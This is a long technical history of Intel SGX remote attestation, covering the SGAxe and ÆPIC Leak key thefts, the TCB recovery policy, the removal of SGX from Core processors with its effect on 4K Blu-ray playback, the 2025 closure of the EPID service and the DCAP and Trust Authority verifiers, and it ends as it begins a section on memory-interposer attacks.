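*CacheOut and SGAxe*, a later talk by van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues, reported that the bot had signed more than 100 quotes within two hours. To prevent abuse, they had set the field that identifies the enclave's builder to a constant value. Their key stayed trusted for a month after they published the paper. They said Intel could not retire the old patch level quickly because SGX users first had to install BIOS updates. This explains why Intel kept trusting the old patch level, but not why it kept trusting this key. EPID's signature revocation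 list is meant for blocking keys that Intel has never seen, and Intel could have used any quote from the bot as the entry.

Intel rated the underlying flaw 6.5 out of 10, or medium severity. Its June bulletin, *IPAS Security Advisories for June 2020* (2020), pointed out that SGAxe relied on a vulnerability Intel had already mitigated in microcode. An attacker also needed control of the machine first, which limits the danger for ordinary software but not for SGX. A news article excerpted in Schneier on Security's *Another Intel Speculative Execution Vulnerability* (2020) calls this "precisely the scenario that SGX is supposed to defend against."

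### Other attacks from 2019 to 2023

SGAxe was one of a series of attacks that needed only software, and they differed in how close they came to attestation.

Plundervolt (2019) corrupted an enclave's calculations instead of reading its memory. Intel let privileged software adjust the processor's voltage, and researchers lowered it until multiplications and encryption steps came out wrong. They used the faulty results to recover cryptographic keys from enclaves, and they also caused memory errors in enclaves whose code was correct. They did not break attestation, although defuse.ca's *Risk Analysis of Intel's SGX and Other TEEs* (2023) considers it plausible that a well-engineered version could have done so. Intel added a lock on the voltage control, and a machine that leaves the control unlocked now attests as ConfigurationNeeded.

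CrossTalk became public with SGAxe in June 2020. It exploited a buffer that all of a processor's cores share, so the attacker no longer had to run on the victim's core. That buffer's contents included outputs of the processor's random number generator, the only source of randomness that SGX trusts. Anyone who learns the random number used to make a signature can usually calculate the signing key. The Hacker News reported that CrossTalk could obtain an enclave's private keys from a different core, but did not mention attestation keys.

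ÆPIC Leak (2022) exploited a design error in the registers of the interrupt controller, the part of the processor that handles signals from devices. When software read the gaps between these registers, which it was never meant to do, the processor sometimes returned leftover data from its caches, including the contents of enclaves. The discoverers read the quoting enclave this way and obtained the keys needed to forge quotes.

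Daniel Moghimi of Google disclosed the Downfall attack in August 2023. It used an instruction that gathers scattered values from memory. During speculative execution, the instruction passed on stale contents of an internal register buffer. Moghimi showed that this leak exposed sealing keys, which Foreshadow and SGAxe had used to get the attestation key. Downfall affected many of the Xeon processors in cloud servers.

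Foreshadow, SGAxe and ÆPIC Leak each yielded attestation keys, roughly two years apart. In March 2023, defuse.ca advised against placing much trust in any trusted execution environment until such discoveries came only about once every three years. It also told developers to assume that SGX would be vulnerable to a publicly known flaw for perhaps six to twelve months at a time.

### How a repair reaches a machine

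Intel responded to SGAxe, as it had to Foreshadow, with TCB recovery, in which it publishes an advisory and new microcode that the owner then has to install. An ordinary system update may not be enough, because SGX repairs needed microcode that the BIOS loads early in startup, and a new BIOS has to come from the machine's manufacturer. An Intel support page describes a user who had loaded the latest microcode through the operating system and still received the attestation status GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE.

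After a machine is running the new microcode and has its new keys, Intel alone takes the last step. On a date it chooses, its service starts reporting machines without the update as out of date. Until then, those machines keep their old status, and any key stolen from them still works.

Under EPID that date applied to every relying party, because only Intel could check a quote. According to Intel (2023), some software vendors wanted a longer grace period, others wanted a shorter one or none, and some wanted it to depend on the service. Intel could not run a separate policy for each vendor, so it picked a default that satisfied most of them. A company that wanted to turn away unpatched customers from the first day could not do so.

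DCAP moves the decision about when to enforce a repair towards the relying party. An operator can create a grace period by delaying the loading of Intel's new verification data. The data usually expire after 30 days, which limits the delay, but Intel's checking library can accept expired data if the caller chooses. A relying party that lets someone else run the check therefore depends on how long that party waits to enforce a repair. Microsoft's *Custom TCB baseline enforcement* warns that the default baseline in its Azure cloud may lag behind Intel's latest, to give customers more time to patch. Customers who want to set their own baseline can use a preview feature.

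### The update of May 2022

On 10 May 2022 Intel disclosed a flaw that let someone with physical access probe a processor's debugging port for sensitive information. One of its own employees had found it. Intel's *2022.1 IPU* (2022), the advisory, rated the flaw 4.9 out of 10 and covered processors from the sixth to the eleventh Core generation as well as several Xeons. It stated that the repair needed a new microcode security version and that a TCB recovery would follow. (IPU stands for Intel Platform Update, the company's scheduled bundle of fixes.)

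Intel first planned to enforce the bundle in June for developers' test systems and in July for live services. It then withdrew both dates in a forum notice by its moderator Sahira_Intel, *Change to Planned Attestation Service (EPID) Enforcement Date for recent microcode/software updates*. Its new goal was to enforce the bundle by 18 April 2023.

| Date | Event | Days since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
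| 10 May 2022 | Intel publishes the advisory | 0 |
| 21 June 2022 | Planned enforcement in the development environment | 42 |
| 19 July 2022 | Planned enforcement in the production environment | 70 |
| 9 August 2022 | Intel discloses ÆPIC Leak | 91 |
| 18 April 2023 | Latest date under the revised goal | 343 |

Intel set the 343 days as an upper limit. On 4 November it added to the notice that plans for a recovery in the fourth quarter of 2022 were available, so enforcement may have come earlier. Even the original plan allowed 70 days in which a missing update would not affect the service's assessment of a machine.

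Suppose a company attests two home computers on 1 September 2022. Both were fully current until May, but only one owner installed the new BIOS, in June. Intel's service gives both computers the same status. The company learns that each has a genuine Intel processor, that the expected enclave produced the report, and that the machine meets the requirements in force before May. It does not learn which computer is still vulnerable, or whether anyone has already exploited the flaw on either one.

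A determined company might have checked for the updates itself. According to Anati's slides, the attestation includes the security version numbers, so the company could have patched one of its own machines and looked for the same numbers elsewhere. But it would have had to work out which numbers to require on each type of processor. Intel's signed verdict exists to save relying parties that work, and Intel's notice said it was postponing the "ability to enforce" the updates through attestation.

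Intel gave two reasons for waiting: feedback from partners and "functional sightings", its term for reports of malfunctions, on some of the affected products. The malfunctions were a good reason to wait, since enforcement would have pushed customers to install microcode that might disrupt their machines. Intel added that they did not make the security repair any less effective. The notice does not describe the partners' feedback, but given the disagreement among vendors over grace periods, some had presumably asked for more time. Under EPID, any extra time applied to everyone.

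The delay mattered more after 9 August, when ÆPIC Leak gave attackers a published method for stealing attestation keys. In *2022.2 IPU* (2022), Intel promised a TCB recovery for that flaw as well. Intel's 19 October revision of the advisory, 71 days after the disclosure, still describes the recovery as planned.

### A year's grace by default

Intel used to release the data for a stricter check on the same date that the check became the default, but it has since separated the two dates. By the time of Downfall, a relying party could get the new verification data on the day of disclosure by adding the setting "early" to its query. Everyone else got the new data by default later, after about six to eight weeks in 2023.

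That interval is now twelve months. Scott_R_Intel, in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, explains that a query without the setting counts as "standard" and returns the older data. Intel's 21st recovery concerns only TDX, the Intel technology that protects whole virtual machines. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, the company disclosed the flaws on 10 February 2026 and will change the default on 10 February 2027. In December 2026, a verifier that uses the default still accepts TDX servers without the February repairs.

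A delay that required a special notice in 2022 has become ordinary policy. But a careful relying party can now opt out, so the risk falls on those who do not know the setting exists. Opting out has a drawback too, because the newest data can be wrong. In May 2025 an oversight at Intel made the "early" data too strict for one flaw, Scott_R_Intel admitted in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*. Machines needed a new BIOS to get the best result, when a repair on the running system should have been enough.

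Operators can now repair some flaws without waiting for a manufacturer's BIOS. They load the microcode from the operating system, shut down all enclaves, run an instruction that raises the security version, and restart the enclaves. Other flaws still need the BIOS. Recovery ends when Intel stops servicing a processor. From Intel's first recovery after that date, checking the processor against Intel's data can no longer give a positive result, whatever its owner installs.

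### What new keys cannot undo

TCB recovery restores trust in future quotes, because a stolen old key cannot sign at the new patch level. By 2020 Intel had long since revoked the keys that Foreshadow exposed. Recovery works only if an update can fix the flaw, and no update could fix those behind WireTap and TEE.fail, the 2025 attacks on server memory.

Recovery does not protect secrets stolen while the old keys were valid. If a service sent a password to a forged enclave in June, it still has to replace that password even if the platform gets a new attestation key in July. A thief who has the old sealing key and a copy of files sealed before the update can still open them. Resealing the files under the new key protects only later copies.

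Van Schaik and colleagues described a case of this kind in their talk. The messaging service Signal had begun to store encrypted backups of users' contacts, each protected by a PIN that was likely to have only four digits. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible combinations, which a computer can try almost instantly. Signal therefore derived the encryption key from the PIN and a long random seed, and kept the seed in enclaves that limited the number of guesses. The enclaves copied the seeds among several servers, and each server proved by attestation that it was genuine before it received them.

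An attacker with a stolen attestation key and access to Signal's network could use a forged quote to add a fake server, ask the other servers for a full copy of their data, and read every seed. With the seeds and the encrypted backups, the attacker could guess PINs without limit. Patching every server the next day would keep out further fake servers, but the attacker would still have the seeds. Signal could issue new seeds and encrypt everything again, but the attacker could still read stolen copies of the old backups by guessing their PINs.

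The researchers stressed that this takes an insider, a hacked server or a legal order, and "cannot" be done from home. They credited Signal with adding defences against speculative execution attacks to its enclave code, though none that stop CacheOut. They advised Signal to require strong passwords, so that a user's backup would remain safe even if the enclave failed to limit password guesses.

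## Ultra HD Blu-ray and the removal of SGX from Core processors

Updates can restore trust in a processor only while Intel still supports SGX on it. Intel dropped SGX from Core, its main processor line for personal computers, starting with the eleventh generation. Press coverage focused on Ultra HD Blu-ray, the disc format for 4K films, because PCs could not play those discs without SGX.

### Why a film disc needed an enclave

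Studios encrypt the films they sell on Blu-ray, so every player needs keys to decrypt them. In a standalone player, the manufacturer controls the hardware that holds the keys. On a PC, the player is an ordinary program, and the PC's owner can inspect its memory while a film is playing.

The first Blu-ray protection scheme, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), failed because of this weakness. According to the abstract of *Full AACSess*, a talk at the CCC hackers' congress in Germany, the body that licenses AACS quickly revoked the first keys that leaked from player software, but people kept extracting new ones from software updates and PlayStation 3 firmware. For 4K discs, the licensing body introduced a second version of AACS, kept its specification secret, and required companies to secure their players better.

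One of those companies was CyberLink, which makes the PowerDVD player for Windows. In October 2021 a moderator on its forum said that software players had to protect the video with a "hardware enforced method" to get a licence for 4K discs, and that SGX was the only such method available. So the rule did not require SGX by name.

SGX suited the studios because it is designed to protect data from whoever controls the machine, which in their case is the customer. The studios also required HDCP 2.2, which encrypts the video signal in the display cable. A user in a Blu-ray.com forum thread with BijouMan (2023) listed what a PC needed: a sixth- to tenth-generation Intel processor with built-in graphics, a monitor plugged into the motherboard's video output, a BIOS that could switch SGX on, a suitable disc drive, and the right versions of Windows and PowerDVD.

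CyberLink also asked customers to be online the first time they played a 4K film, and later referred to the "online authentication" that went with 4K playback. This looks like the kind of remote attestation that Brickell and Li imagined for a media server, but that is an inference, because CyberLink's notices do not describe the exchange.

### Ten years, from Skylake to April 2025

Intel first shipped SGX in 2015 with Skylake, the sixth Core generation, according to *Intel SGX deprecation review* (2022) by the security company HardenedVault. A participant in the Blu-ray.com thread recalled that PowerDVD 17 brought 4K disc playback to Windows PCs in 2017. Intel told customers in 2022 that Core processors from the sixth to the tenth generation could play the discs if SGX was switched on in the BIOS, and that newer ones could not.

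Intel lists SGX under "Deprecated Technologies" in its processor datasheets. Deprecated software features usually still work, but in the twelfth-generation datasheet, Intel (2025) states that the listed technologies "are no longer supported". The list also includes TSX, the transaction feature that the CacheOut attack used to read enclave data. On a separate support page, Intel describes SGX as "not being present" on eleventh-generation and newer processors. Ordinary 1080p Blu-ray discs still play on these processors.

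gHacks published *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* on 14 January 2022, three months after CyberLink's moderator had explained the problem, and other technology sites covered the story within days. Most of them quoted a notice on CyberLink's support site, *Why can’t I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies*. CyberLink wrote that it was no longer feasible to support 4K discs on newer processors and the latest versions of Windows. It advised customers to stay on the seventh to tenth Core generations and to check, before updating Windows or an Intel driver, that the new version still supported SGX.

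Buying a processor with SGX did not guarantee continued playback. CyberLink warned that Intel might also drop SGX from new drivers and firmware for older machines, so a routine update could stop a PC from playing the discs. The FPS Review quoted security researcher Will Dormann's summary: "Don't update your CPU, OS, or drivers". This is poor security advice, especially for SGX, because its fixes are delivered through updates.

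CyberLink then withdrew the feature from older PCs as well, announcing that 4K playback and the online authentication behind it would end in the latest PowerDVD 22 and PowerDVD 365 after October 2023. On Tom's Hardware's forum, whatever_gong82, in *If you own PowerDVD 22 Ultra, Cyberlink has removed 4K UHD Blu-ray*, wrote that version 3526, dated 25 January 2024, removed it. Participants in the Blu-ray.com thread expected existing installations to keep playing older discs, at least until a new film needed keys that the old software lacked.

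According to CyberLink, 4K disc playback was "no longer possible on Windows PC platforms" as of April 2025. Intel closed its EPID attestation service that month. The matching dates suggest but do not prove that the remaining players still depended on the service.

### Where the line falls

Most accounts agree that SGX ended with the tenth generation, but a few documents seem to put the boundary elsewhere.

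| Source | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| Intel support page (2022) | Sixth to tenth generation can play 4K discs |
| CyberLink's notice | Recommends the seventh to tenth generation |
| Dell's support article | Intel advises against using SGX on Comet Lake (tenth) and Rocket Lake (eleventh) |
| HardenedVault (2022) | Names the twelfth generation as the one that drops SGX |
| Intel security advisory (2025) | Names an eleventh-generation Core family among products with an SGX flaw |

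In February 2025 Intel published advisory INTEL-SA-01213, on a flaw in one SGX instruction that could let a user crash the system. The table of affected products in Intel's *2025.1 IPU* (2025) includes the "11th Generation Intel® Core™ Processor Family". This is hard to explain, because Intel says that family has no SGX.

That row also names the Xeon E-2300 family, a line for small servers, and gives both families the same CPU ID, 0xA0671, a code that identifies a chip's design and revision. Intel does offer SGX on the Xeon E-2300. The most likely explanation is that Intel sells one design, Rocket Lake, under two names, with SGX enabled in the server version and disabled in the desktop version. Intel's engineers would then have listed the design because it contains the flaw, without distinguishing the products in which customers can reach the flaw. Another row groups eighth-generation Core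 chips with an earlier Xeon E family in the same way.

The advisory is also a poor guide to which chips have SGX. It leaves out the tenth Core generation, which has SGX, because Intel lists only products that the flaw affects. The advisory therefore doesn't change the cutoff for SGX support, although it suggests that eleventh-generation desktop chips still physically contained the SGX circuits.

Dell's article *PowerDVD unable to play UHD BD video* repeats Intel's advice not to use SGX on Comet Lake, the tenth-generation family, because Intel no longer supported it there. But Intel's support page listed the tenth generation as able to play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. Both can be true if Intel discouraged new uses of SGX on the tenth generation and removed it from the next. Dell dates the playback problem to 17 August 2019, but the article also mentions Rocket Lake, which Intel launched in 2021,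 so at least part of the text must have been written later. The date is therefore weak evidence that Intel had decided to drop SGX by 2019.

### What Intel gave as its reason

Intel's fullest public explanation is one sentence in *Rising to the Challenge*, a blog post by Anil Rao, a vice-president in its technology office. Rao wrote that, for PCs, Intel had moved its security plans away from SGX towards "purpose-built security technologies" that suited its PC partners and the ways people use PCs. The post does not name those technologies or mention attacks, and it calls SGX the "most-deployed, researched and hardened" technology of its kind.

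The rest of the post promotes SGX for servers. Rao wrote that Intel would go "full steam ahead" with it on Xeon, including future single- and multi-processor models, and would add TDX. Intel's support staff were more guarded. When a forum user asked whether the server chips would lose SGX too, an Intel employee replied that the company could not generally comment on future plans but currently had no plans to deprecate it on the supported Xeon Scalable processors. A support article repeats this. Intel has so far kept to this position. In 2025 it was still advertising servers and cloud services with SGX, and the February 2025 advisory includes fourth-generation Xeon Scalable chips.

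### The explanations other people offered

Journalists offered their own explanations for the removal of SGX. What Hi-Fi?'s *Intel discontinues support for UHD Blu-ray discs in its newest PC chips* attributes it to the series of vulnerabilities that researchers had found in SGX. PC Gamer's *Intel 11th and 12th Gen chips can't play 4K blu-rays* cites SmashEx, a 2021 attack, and says SGX "just isn't worth the trouble anymore". Neither article cites Intel for its explanation, so the link between the attacks and the removal is an inference.

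A loss of confidence in SGX's security doesn't fully explain the removal, because Intel was extending SGX to its main server line during the same period. Shortly before the Ice Lake servers arrived, CRN's *Intel Xeon Ice Lake CPUs To Get SGX With Expanded Security Features* reported that SGX had grown slowly because Intel had offered it in only one server line, the entry-level Xeon E. Intel would hardly have moved SGX to machines that hold hospital records if it had given up on the technology's security.

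The attacks may still have influenced Intel's decision to remove SGX, because repairing SGX required BIOS updates that were harder to get onto home computers than onto servers. A data centre operator can update a whole fleet on a schedule. This is a reasonable guess, but nothing Intel published confirms it.

A second explanation is that hardly anyone used SGX on a PC. What Hi-Fi? and PC Gamer both point out that few PCs still have a disc drive, and PC Gamer adds that developers had to write specially for a technology found only in Intel's chips. HardenedVault reports that Intel officially cited "market reasons". Rao's post does not contain that phrase, but its reference to how people use PCs is similar. The customers Rao names also fit this explanation, since none of the examples is a program for home computers. The University of California, San Francisco, used SGX to test medical AI on several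 institutions' data without exposing patients' records, and the other examples are a retailer, an insurer and a pandemic-response project.

The explanation that Intel removed SGX to save chip space has less support. If the eleventh-generation desktop chips still contained the SGX circuits, Intel saved no silicon by switching them off in that generation. It could have saved money on testing, repairs, customer support and the attestation keys that each machine needs, but it has not published what these cost.

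The move to data centres is the best documented of the four. CRN quotes Intel security specialist Ron Perez on bringing SGX to the Xeon Scalable line "in a much bigger way", and notes that AMD already had confidential computing in its mainstream servers. Competition explains why Intel invested in SGX for servers, but not why it dropped SGX from PCs, since it could have kept both. The most plausible explanation is that few PC programs needed SGX, and each new attack made it more expensive to maintain for them.

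### Who lost what

People who bought a new Intel PC lost 4K disc playback immediately, though gHacks pointed out that they could still use a stand-alone player or a games console with a disc drive. Owners of older PCs lost it in stages between 2023 and 2025, even though their hardware had not changed. Owners of AMD machines were unaffected because SGX exists only on Intel processors, so they had never had licensed playback.

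The number of people affected was probably small, because most users of Windows 10 and 11 had never owned a drive that could read 4K discs. One participant in the Blu-ray.com thread declared the discs dead for all 1.4 billion of those users, and another replied that "most people simply don't care". The thread also included a prediction that manufacturers would stop making 4K drives for computers, since no licensed Windows software would remain to play the discs.

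The removal of SGX mainly hurt people who had paid for their films. TorrentFreak's *AnyDVD Supports UHD Blu-Ray Ripping, While Devices Patch Security Holes* reported that dozens of AACS 2.0 keys had leaked online, well before Intel withdrew SGX.

CyberLink lost a feature that set its product apart and could not replace that feature alone. According to TechPowerUp (2022), the Blu-ray association controls the copy protection. A new method would have needed a chip-maker to build it, a studio body to approve it and a software company to pay for the work, for a shrinking audience.

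Some critics had never wanted SGX on PCs. *Intel SGX proves Blu-ray DRM is defective by design*, from Day Against DRM, a campaign against copy restrictions, accepts in principle that a separate part of a computer may handle encryption if the user controls it. The campaigners objected that Intel had made part of the machine off-limits to its owner and used it to serve film companies. From that point of view, removing SGX gave PC owners back some control over their machines.

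Other consumer uses are harder to find, and the coverage in January 2022 was almost entirely about discs. The removal also inconvenienced software developers, who can't run a real enclave on a twelfth-generation PC and need a Xeon machine or a rented server instead. It was a bigger problem for any service that wanted to check programs on its customers' own computers, like the volunteer computing project in the Foreshadow example, because each year a larger share of those customers would own machines that could not produce an SGX quote.

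### A proof that expires with the product

According to CyberLink, a ninth-generation Intel PC bought in 2019 to play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs with PowerDVD could no longer play them by May 2025, even if the discs and drive still worked, the processor still had SGX and nobody had ever attacked the machine. Playback depended on Intel's drivers and firmware, Windows, CyberLink's software and online authentication, and probably Intel's attestation service. Intel, Microsoft and CyberLink could each end playback by withdrawing their part, without the owner's consent.

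Foreshadow and SGAxe made it possible to forge proofs, whereas the removal of SGX leaves honest users with newer machines unable to produce an acceptable proof at all, and no patch can fix this. The relying party can then refuse newer machines, accept a different kind of evidence, or drop the requirement.

The studios' rule required hardware protection but not SGX specifically, so another technology could in principle have replaced SGX. Intel had said it was working on other security technologies for PCs, but no approved replacement had arrived by the time CyberLink gave up. An open standard gives a relying party an alternative only if a second supplier has already built one and the relying party has already agreed to accept it.

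Servers were less affected because Intel kept SGX on Xeon and already had DCAP as a successor to EPID. Continued support on servers also depends on Intel's product plans, and the support staff's assurance covered only the plans Intel had at the time. A relying party whose records must stay checkable for twenty years, longer than most servers remain in use, would need a firmer commitment or evidence from more than one manufacturer.

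## The closing of Intel's EPID attestation service, 2025

On 2 April 2025 Intel closed the Intel Attestation Service, the only means of checking an EPID quote. Machines that could sign only with EPID continued to run but could no longer attest to a remote party. DCAP, the scheme for servers, kept working because relying parties check its quotes themselves, although they still need certificates and status lists from Intel.

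### What Intel did for each quote

Intel had offered the service free of charge since it introduced SGX. A company registered with an Intel account and received an identifier and a secret access key. It could use a development version for testing but needed Intel's approval to use the production version with real customers.

To attest a machine, the company first requested the signature revocation list for the machine's EPID group from Intel. It passed the list to the machine, which needed it to sign the quote, and then sent the finished quote to Intel, optionally with a nonce. The service checked the signature, the revocation lists and the machine's patch level, and returned a signed report with the time, a status and the body of the quote. If the machine had a known weakness, the report also listed the relevant security advisories. The company could reuse a revocation list for later quotes,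 but if Intel had issued a newer one, the machine had to sign again.

Only Intel could read the quotes, which gave it considerable power over the companies that relied on the service. It could refuse a company access to the production version, and in the last version of the interface it also capped how many requests each account could send. The service mistakenly approved the forged quotes from Foreshadow and SGAxe, and a company that doubted a result could not check it with anyone else. The service could also go offline, and Intel's registration instructions told companies to expect emails about planned and unplanned downtime. During an outage, an enclave that already had its secrets could keep running, but a new machine could not join.

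### The shutdown and its reasons

On its SGX forum, Intel announced the closure of every version of the interface. It had already limited access to the development version on 29 September 2024, six months before the service ended. Companies with live products could keep attesting during those months, but anyone building new products on EPID had lost the obvious place to test them. Intel recommended two replacements, DCAP and its newer paid service, Intel Trust Authority.

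Intel said it was closing the service because many of the products that used it had reached or were near the end of their servicing lifetimes. Newer products supported only DCAP, and Intel chose to concentrate on those. It repeated this explanation after the closure. Intel wrote "many" rather than "all", so some owners may have lost attestation on processors that Intel was still servicing.

Intel said it had dropped EPID from its newer Xeon Scalable processors mainly because data-centre customers wanted to rely less on Intel's infrastructure. But these customers already had DCAP, and closing the EPID service gave them nothing more. Their preference explains why the service had fewer users by 2025, but not why Intel ended it for PC owners, who had no alternative.

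On 5 March 2026, eleven months after the closure, Intel (2026) released version 2.28 of its Linux software kit for SGX developers without the functions that programs had called to obtain EPID quotes. A program that still uses them has to switch to the general quoting functions, which work with DCAP. According to Intel (2026), the matching release of the software that runs on users' machines also dropped the EPID quoting enclave and the enclave that fetched EPID keys. The next version of the developer kit, released on 30 April, restored none of this (Intel, 2026).

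### Machines that had only EPID

Moving to DCAP requires new software and a processor feature called Flexible Launch Control, which lets the machine's owner, instead of Intel, decide which enclaves may start. Intel described the feature as new in December 2018, three years after the first SGX processors, and had designed DCAP with its small-server Xeon E line in mind. An earlier version of Intel's attestation page listed DCAP as available only on third-generation Xeon Scalable servers and selected small-server Xeons, and did not mention consumer chips. Sixth-generation desktops cannot use DCAP, but some later PCs may be able to, because Intel's status data cover one Coffee Lake design that it sold both for PCs and as a Xeon E.

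Trust Authority doesn't help such a desktop either, because it checks the same kind of quote as DCAP. The desktop can still run enclaves, open the files they have sealed and let one enclave prove itself to another on the same machine, since all of this uses keys inside the processor. Its enclaves have lost only the ability to prove themselves to an outsider. For PC owners, the visible loss was 4K disc playback, which CyberLink declared impossible on Windows that same month.

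Running enclaves on these machines has become harder too. Without Flexible Launch Control, an enclave needs permission from Intel's launch enclave, which version 2.28 also removed. An owner of an older machine who wants to keep using enclaves on Linux therefore has to stay on version 2.27 or earlier, without later fixes. The notes for version 2.28 still list a sixth-generation Core processor as the minimum hardware, probably because nobody revised that line.

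The closure also affected old records. If a company saved attestations in 2023 for a later audit, the auditor can still confirm that Intel accepted each quote at the recorded time, provided the company kept Intel's signed reports and the certificates that came with them. The auditor can't verify quotes saved without those reports, because only Intel can decrypt their signatures and it no longer offers to check them.

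### Three ways to check a machine

Armin, a developer who used Intel's EPID attestation service, asked on Intel's forum whether it would also verify quotes from newer Xeon processors. Intel's support staff replied that it would not, and that under DCAP the service provider "must build their own attestation service" from Intel's components. Many companies would prefer not to build one, and in 2018 Intel had no plans to build one for them.

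Intel changed its mind within five years. Its Trust Authority service, developed as Project Amber, opened to the public in September 2023, according to Intel (2025). Like the old service, it checks a quote online and returns a signed answer, called a token. It also covers more kinds of hardware, including virtual machines protected by Intel TDX and, since September 2024, Nvidia's H100 GPU. At first, customers had to arrange a subscription through a sales representative. In June 2025, two months after closing the EPID service, Intel made subscriptions free for customers of Microsoft's, Google's and IBM's clouds. Intel's current documentation describes the whole service as free, with optional paid support, and excludes customers living in mainland China.

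The table compares what a relying party needs from Intel at each step.

| Step | EPID with Intel's service | DCAP with cached data | Intel Trust Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting access | An account, plus approval for live use | No account needed | A subscription |
| Before the machine signs | The current revocation list for its group | A certificate for that machine's PCK | The same certificate as under DCAP |
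| Checking the signature | Intel checks every quote | The relying party checks, using stored certificates | Intel checks every quote |
| Judging the patch level | Intel decides the status | The relying party compares it with Intel's signed list | Intel decides, and the customer can add conditions |
| Checking which program ran | The relying party | The relying party | Intel, against the customer's policy |
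| Intel is offline for a day | No new attestations | Attestations continue if the stored data are current | No new tokens |

Under DCAP, the outage in the last row would still matter for a server that arrived that morning, because its operator might need to fetch a new certificate. For servers already in use, a data centre can keep everything needed for attestation on its own network, using a caching service that Intel provides.

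By default, Trust Authority issues a token whether or not the machine meets the customer's policy, and the token lists which policies matched and which did not. A customer who treats any genuine token as a pass would accept a machine that failed the policy check. In April 2024 Intel added an option to withhold the token unless every policy matches, but customers have to turn it on.

Intel calls Trust Authority a neutral third-party verifier. That is fair in relation to the cloud companies, since a customer of Google's cloud doesn't have to rely on Google to vouch for Google's machines. It is less convincing when the machine has an Intel processor, because Intel is then verifying its own product. To address doubts about its own conduct, Intel runs the service's checking code in SGX enclaves and offers an audit report with cryptographic evidence that the expected code produced a given token.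 This guards against a rogue administrator at Intel, but the evidence depends on SGX, so a flaw that let someone forge SGX quotes would weaken both the service and its audit.

If Intel closed Trust Authority as it closed the EPID service, customers with Intel machines could check the same quotes themselves using Intel's open-source DCAP software. They would have to build their own verification service but would not need new processors.

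### What DCAP still needs from Intel

Intel's root key is the hardest part to replace. *Act now* (Beekman, 2025) explains that every check of an Intel quote, for SGX or TDX, ends at a certificate that Intel signed with this key. Intel's verification library has the public half of the key built in. Only Intel can certify its processors, so a relying party that stopped trusting Intel's root would have no certificate chain left to check.

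Intel can also still refuse a machine under DCAP by declining to issue the certificate needed to verify its quotes, whereas under EPID it could reject the quotes themselves. According to Intel's interface documentation, its Provisioning Certification Service refuses requests involving a revoked processor and has no certificate for a processor whose patch level is below the minimum it supports. These refusals have a security purpose. A server with several processors may also need to send Intel fresh registration data after a TCB recovery.

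The status lists need renewal every 30 days. Intel signs them with a certificate that also expires, and the first one, issued on 21 May 2018, was due to expire on 21 May 2025. As the date approached, Kimura asked on Intel's forum whether a replacement would arrive in time, because Kimura's company, Datachain, strictly manages the validity period of everything it receives from Intel (*Intel SGX TCB Signing Certificate Expiry on May 21, 2025*). An Intel moderator replied that Intel had issued a new certificate that day, and Datachain's service continued without interruption.

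Intel may have planned the renewal all along, so the exchange doesn't show that it had forgotten. Verifiers use the same certificate to check both the SGX and the TDX lists. If it had expired, every verifier that enforced expiry dates would have had to stop accepting machines or relax its rules.

Kimura also asked which date counts when the certificate expires before the list it signed, and nobody replied in the thread. A verifier might have downloaded a list on 10 May 2025 that was valid until 9 June. That list was good for 11 days if the certificate's date counts, or 30 days if the list's own date does. Two careful companies could have read the rules differently and reached opposite conclusions about the same server in the last week of May.

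Beekman, who works at Fortanix, a seller of confidential-computing products, describes a less visible problem with these lists. Intel's grace periods leave several versions of a list valid at once, and since the November 2024 recovery those versions can be up to twelve months apart. A verifier that checked only Intel's signature and the dates could not tell an old version from a new one. A cloud provider that had not installed the fixes could therefore pass by supplying an older list.

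Fortanix reported this to Intel in September 2024. In April 2025 Intel began publishing a signed index of the numbers that identify each version, and a verifier can now reject any list whose number is too low for its policy. This closes the gap for verifiers that use the index, but gives them one more item to get from Intel and keep up to date.

Intel's mistakes can also still affect relying parties. The error that made the "early" data too strict for one flaw began in mid-May 2025, and Intel planned the first corrections for 8 August, nearly three months later. In November 2024, Intel's checking library was found to omit some security advisories from its results for TDX machines. In an example anand gave on Intel's forum, a user saw five advisories instead of seven. Intel (2026) published a medium-severity advisory on 11 August 2026 about a similar weakness, in which the TDX library may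 return too little detail for a customer to verify a platform. Under DCAP, a relying party can at least notice such errors, because it has the lists and the quote and can write or buy a different checker.

Another limit is that the newest lists give no positive result for a processor once Intel has stopped servicing it. Intel may offer extended servicing for a fee after routine security updates end. A relying party can also check the signature and decide for itself whether to accept an unsupported processor.

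Companies also have to update their verifiers when Intel changes its interfaces. In *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*, Scott_R_Intel announced that Intel would retire two old versions of the certification service's interface by 30 April 2026, six months later than first planned. Version 4 had been available since 2021. Intel's migration guide lists what users of version 3 must change, including the addresses they query, the name of a response header and the code that reads the status lists, which have a new structure. A company that had not updated an old verifier would be unable to fetch new lists, even though the verifier's cryptography was still sound. Version 4 also lets companies download certificates without an account, under a request limit that all anonymous users share.

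As of December 2026, DCAP is the only kind of remote attestation that SGX supports, according to Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation*. In its 2026 release notes, Intel said that it expected to release the last DCAP version with Windows support in the second half of the year, and that the Linux versions would continue.

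## WireTap and TEE.fail, 2025: keys taken from fully updated servers

Since Intel closed the EPID service, remote attestation of an SGX enclave has been possible only through DCAP, which in practice requires a server. In September and October 2025, two research teams published three attacks on such servers. All three used an interposer, a device placed between the processor and its memory to observe or alter the traffic. Two of the attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, extracted keys that let an attacker forge quotes that pass as genuine. The servers had every available update, and Intel can't fix the weakness with another because it is in the circuits that encrypt the server's memory.

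### What SGX gave up on servers

The first version of SGX, on PCs, encrypted enclave data before sending it to the memory chips and kept a counter for each protected piece of memory. The counter rose with every write and was used in the encryption, so writing the same number to the same address twice sent two unrelated ciphertexts to the memory chips. The counters also let the processor detect any replay of old ciphertexts.

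An attacker who could reset a counter could replay the data that went with it, so the counters needed protection too. Intel arranged them in a tree, in which each level protects the one below, and kept the top level inside the processor. Johnson and colleagues, writing for Intel, explain that this did not suit servers because both ways of protecting more memory had drawbacks. Storing more counters on the chip enlarges the protected memory only in proportion. Adding a level to the tree multiplies the protected memory by eight, but the processor must fetch one more item from memory to check the rest. Developers had also begun to put whole applications into enclaves, which made both problems worse.

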